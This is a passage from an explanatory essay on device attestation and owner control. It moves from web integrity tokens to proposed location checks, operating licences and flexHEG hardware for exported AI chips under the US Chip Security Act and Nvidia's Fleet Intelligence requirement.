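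The website receives only confirmation that a trusted provider has checked the visitor. Apple does not learn which site she is visiting, and the issuer does not learn who she is. Mozilla warns, however, that the issuer and the company vouching for the device could track people if they worked together.

Wiser and colleagues had considered this approach but wanted websites to be able to report mistakes, such as a bot that had received a good verdict. Apple's tokens reveal too little for a vendor to learn from such reports. Google's design disclosed more, partly so that vendors could improve their checks.

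This difference is one possible reason for the milder reaction to Apple. Yoav Weiss, another approver of Chromium features, thought the riskiest part of WEI was that it named the browser, which Apple's tokens don't do. But most of WEI's critics worried about exclusion, and a token that discloses only that a device is approved still lets websites distinguish approved devices from the rest. Mozilla says that presenting one shows a website that the visitor has accepted Apple's rules about software.

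Apple probably also benefited from less publicity. Daniel Shumway, a commenter in the Chromium discussion, thought Apple's tokens should have drawn the same objections. He argued that ordinary users trust Google less and watch its proposals more closely, and that Chromium's open process lets them do so. But WEI was public for about ten weeks before many people noticed, so openness alone did not cause the protests.

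Market share best explains the difference between Apple's tokens and Google's proposal. Lauren Liberda, another commenter, argued that no website would cut off the 80 per cent of internet users who did not have Apple's tokens. Another participant put Chrome's share at more than 65 per cent. If Safari and Chrome had both supported attestation on all devices, only about 15 per cent of users would have been without it, and a site might have been willing to lose them.

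Alex Russell, a Microsoft engineer who works on Chromium, replied that market share understates Apple's influence because its customers are wealthier. He put their share of revenue at 89 per cent, without giving a source. Even if that figure is right, a business that required Apple's tokens would lose 11 per cent of its revenue, which is a strong reason to keep admitting users without them. The critics also expected Apple's approach to become as harmful as WEI if other browsers adopted it, which suggests that they objected less to Apple's tokens mainly because fewer people had them.

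### Limiting visitors without checking their devices

By the September 2023 meeting, Pfeiffenberger was looking for a way to limit how often someone could use a site, even if that person's phone had an unlocked boot loader. This is a narrower aim than judging the whole device. Many kinds of abuse are profitable only in large quantities, so a ticket seller may not need to know what software a buyer runs if it can stop her from making 10,000 purchases.

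A bot can pretend to be a new visitor each time, so a limit has to depend on something that is hard to duplicate. Apple's system uses the device. Mozilla proposes using other things people already have, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an established account. It began sketching the design, called Private Access Control Tokens, with Cloudflare, Chrome and others at a W3C workshop in May 2026.

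For example, a VPN company could give each subscriber a few tokens. When a subscriber visits the ticket seller, her browser exchanges a token for a credential with a hidden balance. The seller learns that one of the companies it trusts has vouched for her, but not which one. It can raise the balance if she behaves well and lower it if she doesn't, without learning what the balance is or recognising her on her next visit.

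The system would work with any operating system, because nobody checks what the owner's device runs. But the seller can't treat a customer with a strong recommendation better at first than one with a weak recommendation, because that would reveal who had vouched for her. Someone with no recommendation would still have to solve a CAPTCHA or create an account. Sites might also come to trust only a few large companies, which would then become gatekeepers. Mozilla hopes to prevent this by letting sites score the companies without identifying visitors, but the design still needs a thorough security analysis.

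### The version for apps

On the day it withdrew WEI, Google (2023) announced a narrower replacement, the Android WebView Media Integrity API. WebView lets an app's developer read or change the web pages that the app displays, so a dishonest app that embeds a music service's player could alter the player or record what the listener does in it. The API lets the music service request a verdict on the integrity of both the app and the phone.

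The verdict contains no number that identifies the user or phone, and the app can withhold its name. Google planned a trial with selected media companies in early 2024. It limited the tool to phones with Google's services and said it had no plans to extend it beyond embedded media.

The tool still existed in 2026. Google's *WebViewMediaIntegrityApiStatusConfig*, a reference page for developers, describes it as on by default, with the app's name included. Developers can withhold the name or turn the tool off, for all websites or particular ones. In May, Google released version 1.16 of the software library that contains the setting. The page does not name any media companies that use the tool, so it is hard to judge how widely it is used.

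Google had a reasonable case for treating WebView differently, because a fraudulent app can harm both the listener and the music service. The service also needs to check the phone, since a modified operating system could misreport the app. But the owner's phone can then fail the check even if the app is legitimate. The developer controls the setting, and the owner's only sure way to decline is to stop using the player. Google's announcement did not mention a holdback, so a media company can require a passing verdict without losing a random share of its audience.

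## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over AI chips that report their location

Banks and game companies use attestation to check a device's software, but in 2025 members of the US Congress proposed checking the location of AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. Companies in many other countries can still buy them, and some then reach China through resellers and front companies. American authorities believe Chinese firms have obtained billions of dollars' worth of hardware despite the restrictions, mostly through smuggling networks in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026).

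Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, wanted AI chips to contact a secure server whenever they went online, so that the communication delay would show roughly where they were. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* adds that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly tracks its own AI chips similarly to prevent theft. Alphabet's tracking serves the chips' owner, whereas Foster proposed tracking chips whose owners might want to hide them.

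### Timing a signed reply

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company has bought AI chips for a data centre in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore. The verifier has a server in Singapore, called a landmark server because its position is known. A location check would go like this:

1. The server notes the time and sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
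3. The server notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The server calculates how far away the key can be, using this rule:

greatest distance = signal speed × reply time / 2

The rule divides by two because the signal has to travel out and back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, each leg took at most 5. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300,000 km a second, so the key is at most about 1,500 km from the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km.

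Hainan, an island in the far south of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A signal sent from Singapore to Hainan and back would take at least 13 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 20 through fibre.

| Reply time | Limit at the speed of light | Limit in fibre | Could the key be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | No |
| 16 milliseconds | 2,400 km | 1,600 km | Only with a connection faster than fibre |
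| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 4,000 km | Yes, but it could also be in Johor |

A chip in Johor could take 40 milliseconds to reply because cables rarely run straight, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 4 milliseconds, the server could subtract that from a 10-millisecond reply time and reduce the chip's maximum distance in fibre to 600 km. This is safe only if nobody can make the chip sign faster.

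An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the key is close, but a slow one is weak evidence of where it is. Without the random number, an operator could collect signatures in advance and store them on a computer in Singapore. Relaying the request to a genuine chip in China, like the trick the LWN reader described in 2003, would also fail because the detour takes too long.

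Timing works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there could show that a chip was not in China only if the chip's reply arrived in less than a millisecond, and signing the reply alone might take longer. A company in Hanoi might need an inspector to confirm that its chips were still there.

### Why the key has to stay in the chip

The server measures the distance to the key, which is the same as the distance to the chip only if the key cannot leave the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could copy it to a computer in Singapore, which would answer every check on time while the chip ran in China. If the key were in a separate component on the circuit board, the smuggler could leave that component in Singapore.

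The operator of a data centre has unlimited physical access to its chips, as a PC owner had to her TPM in 2002. But smuggling chips would take more work than copying films. One extracted key could be enough to release a film to everyone, but someone smuggling 1,000 AI chips would need to extract 1,000 keys, because a verifier checks for a different key from each chip.

Suppose a chip sells in China for $10,000 more than the smuggler paid for it (an invented figure). The smuggler would still profit if extracting the chip's key cost $2,000, but not if it cost $15,000. The protection therefore only has to make extraction cost more than the smuggler would earn. A software flaw that exposed keys in bulk would be much more serious, because it would bring the cost per chip close to zero. Foreshadow showed in 2018 that such a flaw was possible in Intel's enclaves.

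A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent the chips in Johor over the internet, and the chips would still report their location correctly. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced separate rules on this kind of remote access.

### What silence proves

If smuggled chips can run without answering location checks, their new owners can block the checks instead of faking the answers. The server then gets no reply, just as it would from a chip that is broken, in storage, or on a network cut off from the internet.

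In a hypothetical example, companies have exported 10,000 chips and smugglers have taken 50 of them to China. In the first week, the 50 smuggled chips do not report their location, but neither do 300 others that are offline for ordinary reasons, so only one in seven of the chips that fail to report is in China. After two months, the operators have reconnected or accounted for all but 20 of the 300, so 50 of the 70 chips still unaccounted for, or 71 per cent, are in China. A failure to report does not prove that any particular chip was smuggled, but inspectors now have 70 chips to look for instead of 10,000.

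Google's engineers planned a holdback for Web Environment Integrity, in which some genuine devices would deliberately send no attestation, so that websites could not treat a missing one as suspicious. A location check, by contrast, becomes more useful as more honest chips report, which also makes it harder for an honest owner to refuse without attracting attention.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

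Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Bill Huizenga, the Republican who had introduced the House bill, revised it again in June so he could propose adding it to the annual defence bill.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's text with the original. The June column comes from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

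| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring a first security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, after a report to Congress |
| Duty to report failed checks and tampering | Required, within 180 days | Required, within 1 year | Commerce may require it, within 1 year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional | Optional |

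If the June version became law on 31 December 2026, the Commerce Department would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and finish them by the end of the year. The department could take until the end of 2028 to study stronger mechanisms and until the end of 2030 to require them. It could also act before any of these deadlines. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, suspects that industry pressure produced the longer deadlines.

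Reuters described the bill as requiring chipmakers to track their AI processors, but the text is less specific. It requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The June version lists four kinds:

- **Inspections.** Someone regularly audits the chips or takes an inventory at the buyer's approved site.
- **Company statements.** An American company, its subsidiary or another company that Commerce considers reliable regularly confirms that it can account for all the chips. An American company or subsidiary must also show that it keeps secure control of them, including during repair and disposal. The bill calls these statements "attestations", but a company makes them rather than a chip.
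- **Location pings.** Secure software or firmware on the chip answers a trusted landmark server, as in the Johor example.
- **Other methods.** Commerce may accept anything else that provides enough confidence that the chip is not in a prohibited country.

A draft published by the House Rules Committee in July 2025 already listed inspections. Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies, so an American cloud company in Johor might only have to sign a statement while a Malaysian competitor there had to answer pings.

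Rehman objects that regular inspections give a cheat time to move incriminating objects off-site, and would prefer random visits like those in nuclear inspections. But a chip inspector wants to see that the chips are still there, so a company that had sold them would have to borrow others or display imitations. Surprise visits would make that harder, and so would having each chip sign a random number during the inspection.

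### Reports and limits

The committee's version would require a report to the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a prohibited country, after allowing reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Evidence of tampering would also require a report. A chip that stopped answering pings could therefore lead to a report even without evidence of smuggling. The June text describes the same duty but says that the final rule "may" include it. Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it.

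Huizenga's text also includes limits that address the strongest objections. It states that none of its provisions direct Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone turn off the chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside an approved area. The text also does not direct Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware, or to apply any of its rules to chips in the United States.

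These limits prevent Commerce from claiming that the bill requires it to order a kill switch, but they do not ban kill switches, and another clause preserves all of Commerce's other enforcement powers. The bill itself would not disable or slow a smuggled chip, even after the authorities had found it.

### Who would have to comply

The bill would mainly require anyone exporting the chip, or transferring it within a foreign country, to make sure it had an approved mechanism. The exporter would probably pass many of the obligations on to the buyer by contract. A buyer that resold the chip in its own country would also be making a transfer covered by the bill.

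The May 2025 bill made companies holding export licences responsible for reporting. The June version requires Commerce to seek public comments before deciding who must report. Commerce could also require information from people who design, make, sell, distribute or physically guard the chips. A factory that only manufactures another company's design would not have to meet the chip security requirements.

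The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, mainly for the equivalent of ten more full-time employees. It also estimated that companies without licences would spend less than $214 million a year on supplying information. But it did not count the new licence conditions as a mandate on industry, because companies already needed permission to export these chips. The estimate therefore doesn't address chipmakers' concerns about the cost of building and running location checks.

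Chips in the United States would be exempt, so two companies with the same model of processor could have very different obligations. Most owners covered by this bill would be foreign companies with no vote in the United States, whereas owners in the disputes over PCs and phones could at least complain to their own governments or try to change their laws.

### Where the bill stands

In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* reported that the Senate would add the Act to its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. On 14 July the Senate failed to begin debate on its version, and on 22 July the House passed its own by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

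By 11 November the Senate's text of the defense bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, said he would work to keep the provisions in the final bill. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also called on Congress to pass the Act (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, 2026).

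Congress was still considering the Act on 3 December. The head of an advocacy group told Marketplace that at least a couple of the chip measures had as much as a 65 per cent chance of passing (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). The final text could differ from both Huizenga's amendment and the committee's version.

### China's questions and Nvidia's "no backdoors"

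The proposal caused trouble for Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, long before Congress could vote on it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip had a backdoor, a hidden way to get into it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia had designed the H20 for sale in China under American export rules.

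Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post arguing that they should not have backdoors or kill switches either. He warned that hackers and hostile governments could exploit any secret way in. He rejected comparisons between a kill switch and the features that let a phone's owner find or erase it remotely, because those features are optional and the user controls them.

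His warning is a good argument against a kill switch, since anyone who stole the means to operate it could shut down other people's computers. It is a much weaker argument against a timed ping, because signing a random number does not let anyone run a program on the chip or turn it off. The software that sends the reply could still have flaws, though, and an update could give it new functions.

The Chinese regulator shared Schoen's worry about undocumented features, and Nvidia could not easily prove that its chips had none. Publishing the location software would help, but it would not show what else the hardware could do. A Tom's Hardware reader predicted that no sensible country would give another country so much control over its critical infrastructure.

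Nvidia's sales depend less on Chinese buyers than they did, and the company said in August 2026 that its revenue from chips for Chinese data centres was near zero. The buyers whose trust it could now lose are mainly in other countries, and their chips would answer the pings used to check their location.

### Could chipmakers do it?

The bill's sponsors said in May 2025 that the necessary technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable.

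Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had been more confident in private. He said they told him in technical discussions about the bill that of course they could do it, but had never put this in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia neither confirmed his account nor responded to requests for comment. Foster co-sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in showing that it is practical.

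His account is plausible because Nvidia had already built much of the technology. In December 2025 the company presented Fleet Intelligence, software that helps customers monitor their chips, and confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country the chips were in. The software can estimate this from the delay in communicating with servers. This suggests that country-level location checks can work, at least for Nvidia's newer chips. But Fleet Intelligence was optional for customers, and a check meant to catch smugglers has to work against people trying to defeat it.

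Infobae also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September 2026 that pings were the cheapest of the available methods. MIT Technology Review considered them the hardest to evade. But the authorities would still need inspectors to look for the chips that did not answer.

Nvidia also disputed the need for checks. In October it said the known diversion of American chips was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. That may be true even if smugglers moved billions of dollars' worth. But the known cases exclude undetected smuggling, and supporters want location checks mainly to find it.

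Supporters also argue that China needs these chips too much for the US government to rely on paperwork. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the bill, quotes a former US official's estimate that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as those of Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill would spread the best existing security practices and that the Trump administration and industry had both contributed to it.

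The *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Huizenga's office, also appeals to buyers by saying that better detection of smuggling could let the United States relax export controls and send larger shipments to more countries. AARG!Anonymous made a similar argument about film players in 2002.

A Malaysian company would benefit from location checks if the United States would otherwise refuse to sell it chips. That is a real possibility, because the Commerce Department said in November 2026 that it would restrict shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A company that could have bought the chips anyway would only gain an obligation. The June text contains no promise to buyers in return. It calls for Commerce to recommend possible changes to export controls, but the government could ignore the recommendations.

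### Nvidia makes its own tool compulsory

Nvidia began requiring some customers to use location checks before Congress had decided whether to mandate them. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol their chips in Fleet Intelligence to be official Nvidia partners. Partners get a public endorsement and preferential access to chips.

On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) everywhere outside the United States. Congress was examining Nvidia's export compliance and reports about its chief executive at the time. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard, confirms the announcement. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* adds that the tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia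 products for Commerce Department audits.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs an open-source program on its servers that reads data from the chips without changing them and sends the data to an online service run by Nvidia. The program supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses attestation to confirm that the components are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration. The evidence from Hopper chips is probably weaker, because without a signature from the chip, an operator could alter the program to report false data.

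Bloomberg reported that the tool did not by default require customers to share their location with Nvidia or the American government. A spokesperson had said that regulators who wanted the data would ask customers directly. This gives customers some control over disclosure, but less than if the data never left their own servers. A cloud company that must use the tool for government audits has little freedom to keep its location private.

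Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 processors, a small fraction of the millions it has sold. That figure measures how widely customers use the tool, not how many smuggled chips it would catch. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for companies that refuse. Nvidia also has not given a start date or specified which chips the requirement covers, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

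The company will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. This is sensible because inspectors can examine chips that do not respond to location checks, but it works only if the inspections take place. In December 2025 Nvidia promised to revisit the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating and that denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 Nvidia declined to say whether it had.

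The requirement weakens Reber's distinction between a backdoor and an optional feature controlled by the user, because Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for the affected cloud companies. But the requirement does not contradict Nvidia's statement that its chips have no backdoors, since reporting a location does not let anyone control the chip.

### What the owner can still refuse

The owner is now usually a company with a data centre, and what it can still control depends on how the location check works. The table shows the three main methods in the bill and the two ways Nvidia offers its tool.

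| Version | Who is bound | Switching off or declining | Misreporting | Own keys | Inspecting the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act, with inspections | The exporter, and the buyer by contract | The buyer can turn inspectors away, but this may lead to a report | Possible with borrowed or imitation chips | Not relevant | The buyer sees what the inspectors see |
| Act, with company statements | The company controlling the chips | It can refuse to sign, but must then accept another method | Possible, but illegal | Not relevant | The company writes the statement |
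| Act, with pings | The exporter, and the operator by contract | The operator can block replies, but silence may lead to a report | Requires the chip's key | No use unless the verifier accepts them | Depends on whether the software is public |
| Nvidia's tool, optional | Nobody | Yes | Difficult on chips with attestation | No use unless Nvidia accepts them | The program is open source |
| Nvidia's tool, foreign neoclouds | The cloud company, under Nvidia's rules | Nvidia has not announced the penalty | Difficult on chips with attestation | No use unless Nvidia accepts them | The program is open source |

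Company statements leave the owner the most control, because the law can punish a false statement but the chip doesn't prevent one. Commerce would probably offer this method mainly to American companies. Pings stop the owner from misreporting the chip's location, but the owner can still leave them unanswered, since the chip keeps working.

How much an owner loses by refusing to report a chip's location depends on whether it can buy chips elsewhere, as Schoen argued about banks and browsers. A cloud company that refuses Nvidia's terms has few other suppliers, and if FDD Action's estimate is even roughly right, a Chinese chip would be a poor substitute. Nvidia therefore has more power over a neocloud than most banks have over a customer with an unusual phone.

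Foster plans to go further by proposing a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before going online, so an owner who blocked the check could no longer use the chip normally.

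## What owner control could mean for AI chips that must prove compliance

Foster's planned licence and the milder location checks in the Chip Security Act both require proof from owners, some of whom have something to hide. Schoen wanted PC owners to be able to misreport what they ran, but giving chip owners that ability would undermine compliance checks more than any other form of owner control.

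### Twenty diverted chips

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether 1,000 exported AI chips are still where their buyers said they would be. The owners of 20 chips have secretly shipped them to a prohibited country. Another 30 chips belong to honest owners who would rather not report, perhaps because they distrust the government that wants the reports. Nobody has extracted a key from any chip. The reports depend on what the design lets owners do:

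| What owners can do | Approved location | Other location | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only report accurately | 980 | 20 | 0 |
| Misreport | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Decline to report | 950 | 0 | 50 |

With Owner Override, a bank could still have found infected PCs, because their owners had no reason to hide a virus. A chip regulator, however, is looking for owners who break the rules. The owners of the 20 diverted chips would make them all report an approved location, while honest owners would gain nothing from misreporting, so the override would hide exactly the cases the regulator wanted to find. The reports could still expose a chip stolen by a thief who didn't know the owner's password, but that would help the owner more than the regulator.

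If owners can decline to attest but can't fake an attestation, the 20 diverted chips are among the 50 that didn't attest. Inspectors who look for all 50 will find 30 and know that 20 are gone. If they instead checked 50 of the 1,000 chips at random, they would discover only one missing chip on average.

This works only if most honest owners choose to report. If the owners of 500 properly located chips declined, there would be 520 unreported chips, and 50 inspections would reveal about two missing ones. The regulator also has to treat a failure to report as a reason to inspect, not as an offence. If the regulator takes no further action once it finds the chip, an honest owner can safely refuse to report. If it cuts off supplies to anyone who doesn't report, the owner is in the same position as Schoen's bank customer, who could decline to attest but would then lose the service.

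Even a prompt inspection may come too late. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers re-export chips through shell companies that then disappear. Inspectors checking on an unresponsive chip might find only an empty office, which could help them stop the next shipment but not recover the chip.

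### What could remain of the five powers

The other powers are easier to preserve than misreporting, at least in part:

| Power | What a compliance check could leave the owner |
|---|---|
| Switching attestation off | Turning it off permanently and accepting regular inspections instead |
| Declining a request | Refusing, after which an inspector visits |
| Misreporting | Nothing false, but possibly a less precise report |
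| Installing one's own keys | Adding keys for the owner's own purposes, without replacing the regulator's |
| Inspecting the report | Reading the software and each report before it leaves |

An owner who switches attestation off is in effect declining every request in advance, so a regulator could allow it on terms similar to those for declining a single request. A company with all its chips in one room might prefer a yearly visit from inspectors over software that contacts a foreign server.

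A company could use its own keys to check that nobody had stolen its chips, or to make promises to its customers. But the regulator would ignore reports signed with those keys, because the company could use them to sign false reports.

### Operating licences

Proposals for compliance chips have so far focused more on the regulator's powers than on the owner's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published an early proposal, *Secure, Governable Chips*, in January 2024. The paper argues that export controls must be very broad to work on their own, and that this makes American companies less competitive. It proposes adding controls to the chips themselves, including an operating licence. The research organisation RAND described a similar mechanism that month and called it offline licensing.

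An operating licence would work roughly like this:

1. The chip leaves the factory with the licence issuer's public key. The issuer could be the manufacturer or a regulator.
2. The issuer signs a licence for that chip, valid for 90 days, say.
3. The chip checks the signature and works until the licence expires.
4. If the issuer learns that someone has diverted the chip, it refuses to renew the licence.

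Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner controls what information reaches the chip, and so could block a signal from the issuer telling the chip to stop. A licence expires without any signal, so nobody can block it from expiring.

A licensed chip therefore stops working if it gets no new licence, whereas a chip that ignores a location ping keeps working. If the 20 diverted chips had 90-day licences with expiry dates spread evenly, they would work for another 45 days on average after the regulator discovered them. The 30 chips whose honest owners refused to report would also stop if the regulator made reporting a condition of renewal. Those owners could still refuse, but they would lose the use of their chips.

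Researchers disagree about how soon this could work. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that a firmware update could add a basic version within a year to existing chips that have some fairly common security features. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a skilled physical attack could defeat firmware at a single weak point, and proposes building thousands of security blocks into each chip that check for permission separately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists hardware-enforced licensing and off-switches among the mechanisms that need more research.

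### The guarantee processor

In 2024, David Dalrymple proposed a more ambitious design, a chip that would enforce agreed rules by itself, so that no authority needed to know who owned it or where it was. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass such a chip's check without permanently disabling the chip, and that the people who make the rules be able to change them without new hardware.

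Dalrymple, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann developed the idea into "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, in three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency. Aarne had also co-written the CNAS report. The flexHEG design would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which could read all the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

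The same hardware could leave owners with a great deal of control or with very little:

| Design | Who sets the rules | Who holds the keys | What the owner may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | A regulator or the manufacturer | The issuer holds the key that signs licences | The licence, and any firmware the manufacturer publishes |
| Embedded off-switch | Whoever authorises use, possibly several parties together | Those parties hold the authorisation keys | Depends on what the chip designer publishes |
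| FlexHEG that only reports | Authorities may demand proof, but the chip enforces nothing | The chip holds the key that signs its reports | The open design, and what each report claims |
| FlexHEG with the owner's own commitment | The owner, who cannot cancel the rule early | The chip holds the key that proves the commitment | The open design and the rule |
| FlexHEG with joint rules | A group of states | Each state holds a key for approving updates | The open design and the current rules |

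A chip that only reports best preserves the owner's power to refuse. The owner always knows what the chip is proving and can always decline. Any penalty, such as an end to further sales, comes from outside the chip.

AI chips could let owners bind themselves, which is new in this history. An AI company could set its chips to block, for six months, any training run above a certain size, and a rival could verify that the company had no way to reverse the setting. AARG!Anonymous defended attestation in 2002 because it let people show that they would keep their promises. But a company's commitment is voluntary only if nobody with power over the company demands it, and a chip supplier could make it a condition of sale.

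### Reporting one fact

A TPM quote describes the software on a PC in enough detail for a bank to reject an unfamiliar browser, but a compliance chip could report much less. Suppose a treaty forbids training an AI model with more than 20 units of computation. Three chips contribute 3, 4 and 5 units, and each chip's guarantee processor signs a receipt for its share. The processors add the receipts and sign a single statement that the total is below 20. The verifier doesn't learn that the total was 12 or what the model does.

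The chip could likewise reveal little about its location. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could contact a landmark server without identifying itself, time the reply, and then sign a statement that it is in an allowed area. If the landmark does the timing instead, the chip could delay its answer so that the result shows little more than that the chip is in the allowed area. The owner could then withhold the chip's exact location but not falsify it, and a compliance check cannot leave the owner any more power to misreport than that.

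A narrow report can help an honest owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that accurate location reports could make export controls easier to comply with, because owners could use them as evidence that they had not diverted their chips. A regulator who learns only that a chip is in Malaysia also can't use the report to favour one company's software, which was Schoen's main fear about PCs.

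But proving a narrow statement may require a lot of information. To prove that it never trained a forbidden model, a company would have to account for all of its chips' computing and idle time. The guarantee processor could keep those records private, but it would still have to collect them. Owners would have to trust that no later update would send the records elsewhere.

A chip also cannot measure some facts, such as its user's purpose. A program that searches for security holes does the same calculations whether its user plans to repair the holes or exploit them. A regulator who cared about the purpose would need evidence about people and contracts, so a chip that reported only one fact would not be enough.

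### Open code and sealed hardware

Because the guarantee processor sees everything, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes publishing the processor's design and software so that outsiders can check it for hidden surveillance and control. This is more practical than publishing the design of a whole AI chip, since the processor is smaller and contains fewer trade secrets.

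Publishing the code only partly addresses Schoen's worry about undocumented features, because an owner also has to know that the chip in the data centre matches the published design. The owner can't open the enclosure to check, since that might erase the keys or destroy the chip. Owners would instead need the right to have someone else inspect a sample chip, destroying it in the process.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes testing about one finished device in a thousand, with detailed physical imaging for at least some of them. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, this would give a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. With only 20 altered devices, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. Sampling is therefore much more likely to find a backdoor in a large batch than one meant for a single customer. To address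 this, the paper also proposes distributing chips to buyers at random, so that a saboteur couldn't predict who would get the altered ones.

Two rival groups of states could instead each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the chip would work only when their outputs agreed. Neither group would then have to trust the other's processor. But either group could stop the chip by making its processor give a different output, so each would gain a way to disable the other's computers.

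Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that if manufacturers built them into new chips, those chips would replace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after serious work began. If Nvidia began in January 2027, that would be between late 2030 and late 2034.

### Why a signed report still needs a visit

The 2025 research on SGX showed that someone with physical possession of a server can defeat its attestation. Petrie and Aarne had already judged that workload checks based on today's protected processors were probably not secure against a skilled attacker with unlimited access to the machine. They thought such checks might still be good enough within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them.

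This weakens the diverted-chip example, which assumed that nobody had extracted a key. If the 20 dishonest owners had extracted theirs, they could fake the replies, and the regulator would again see no sign of diversion. Inspectors would therefore have to check some chips that had reported correctly, as well as the silent ones. Checking 50 of the 1,000 at random would give them a nearly two-in-three chance of finding that at least one chip was missing.

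Seals would make such visits more useful. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it, without having to destroy anything. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for a chip that only reports on what it has done. A chip that must follow rules in future needs an enclosure that disables it before an attacker can bypass those rules. Combining reports with visits can therefore allow simpler hardware and reduce the owner's risk of losing an expensive chip to a false alarm.

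Seals can fail too. Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seals that people apparently learned to defeat. The two would add cameras, and think an owner would struggle to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie would also have chips record when they were switched off, so that an inspector could ask why.

### Who approves the updates

An owner who has inspected version 1 of the software is not protected if someone can force version 2 on the chip. For chips that enforce international rules, Aarne and Petrie would give several states joint control. With the United States, China and the European Union as approvers, it might work like this:

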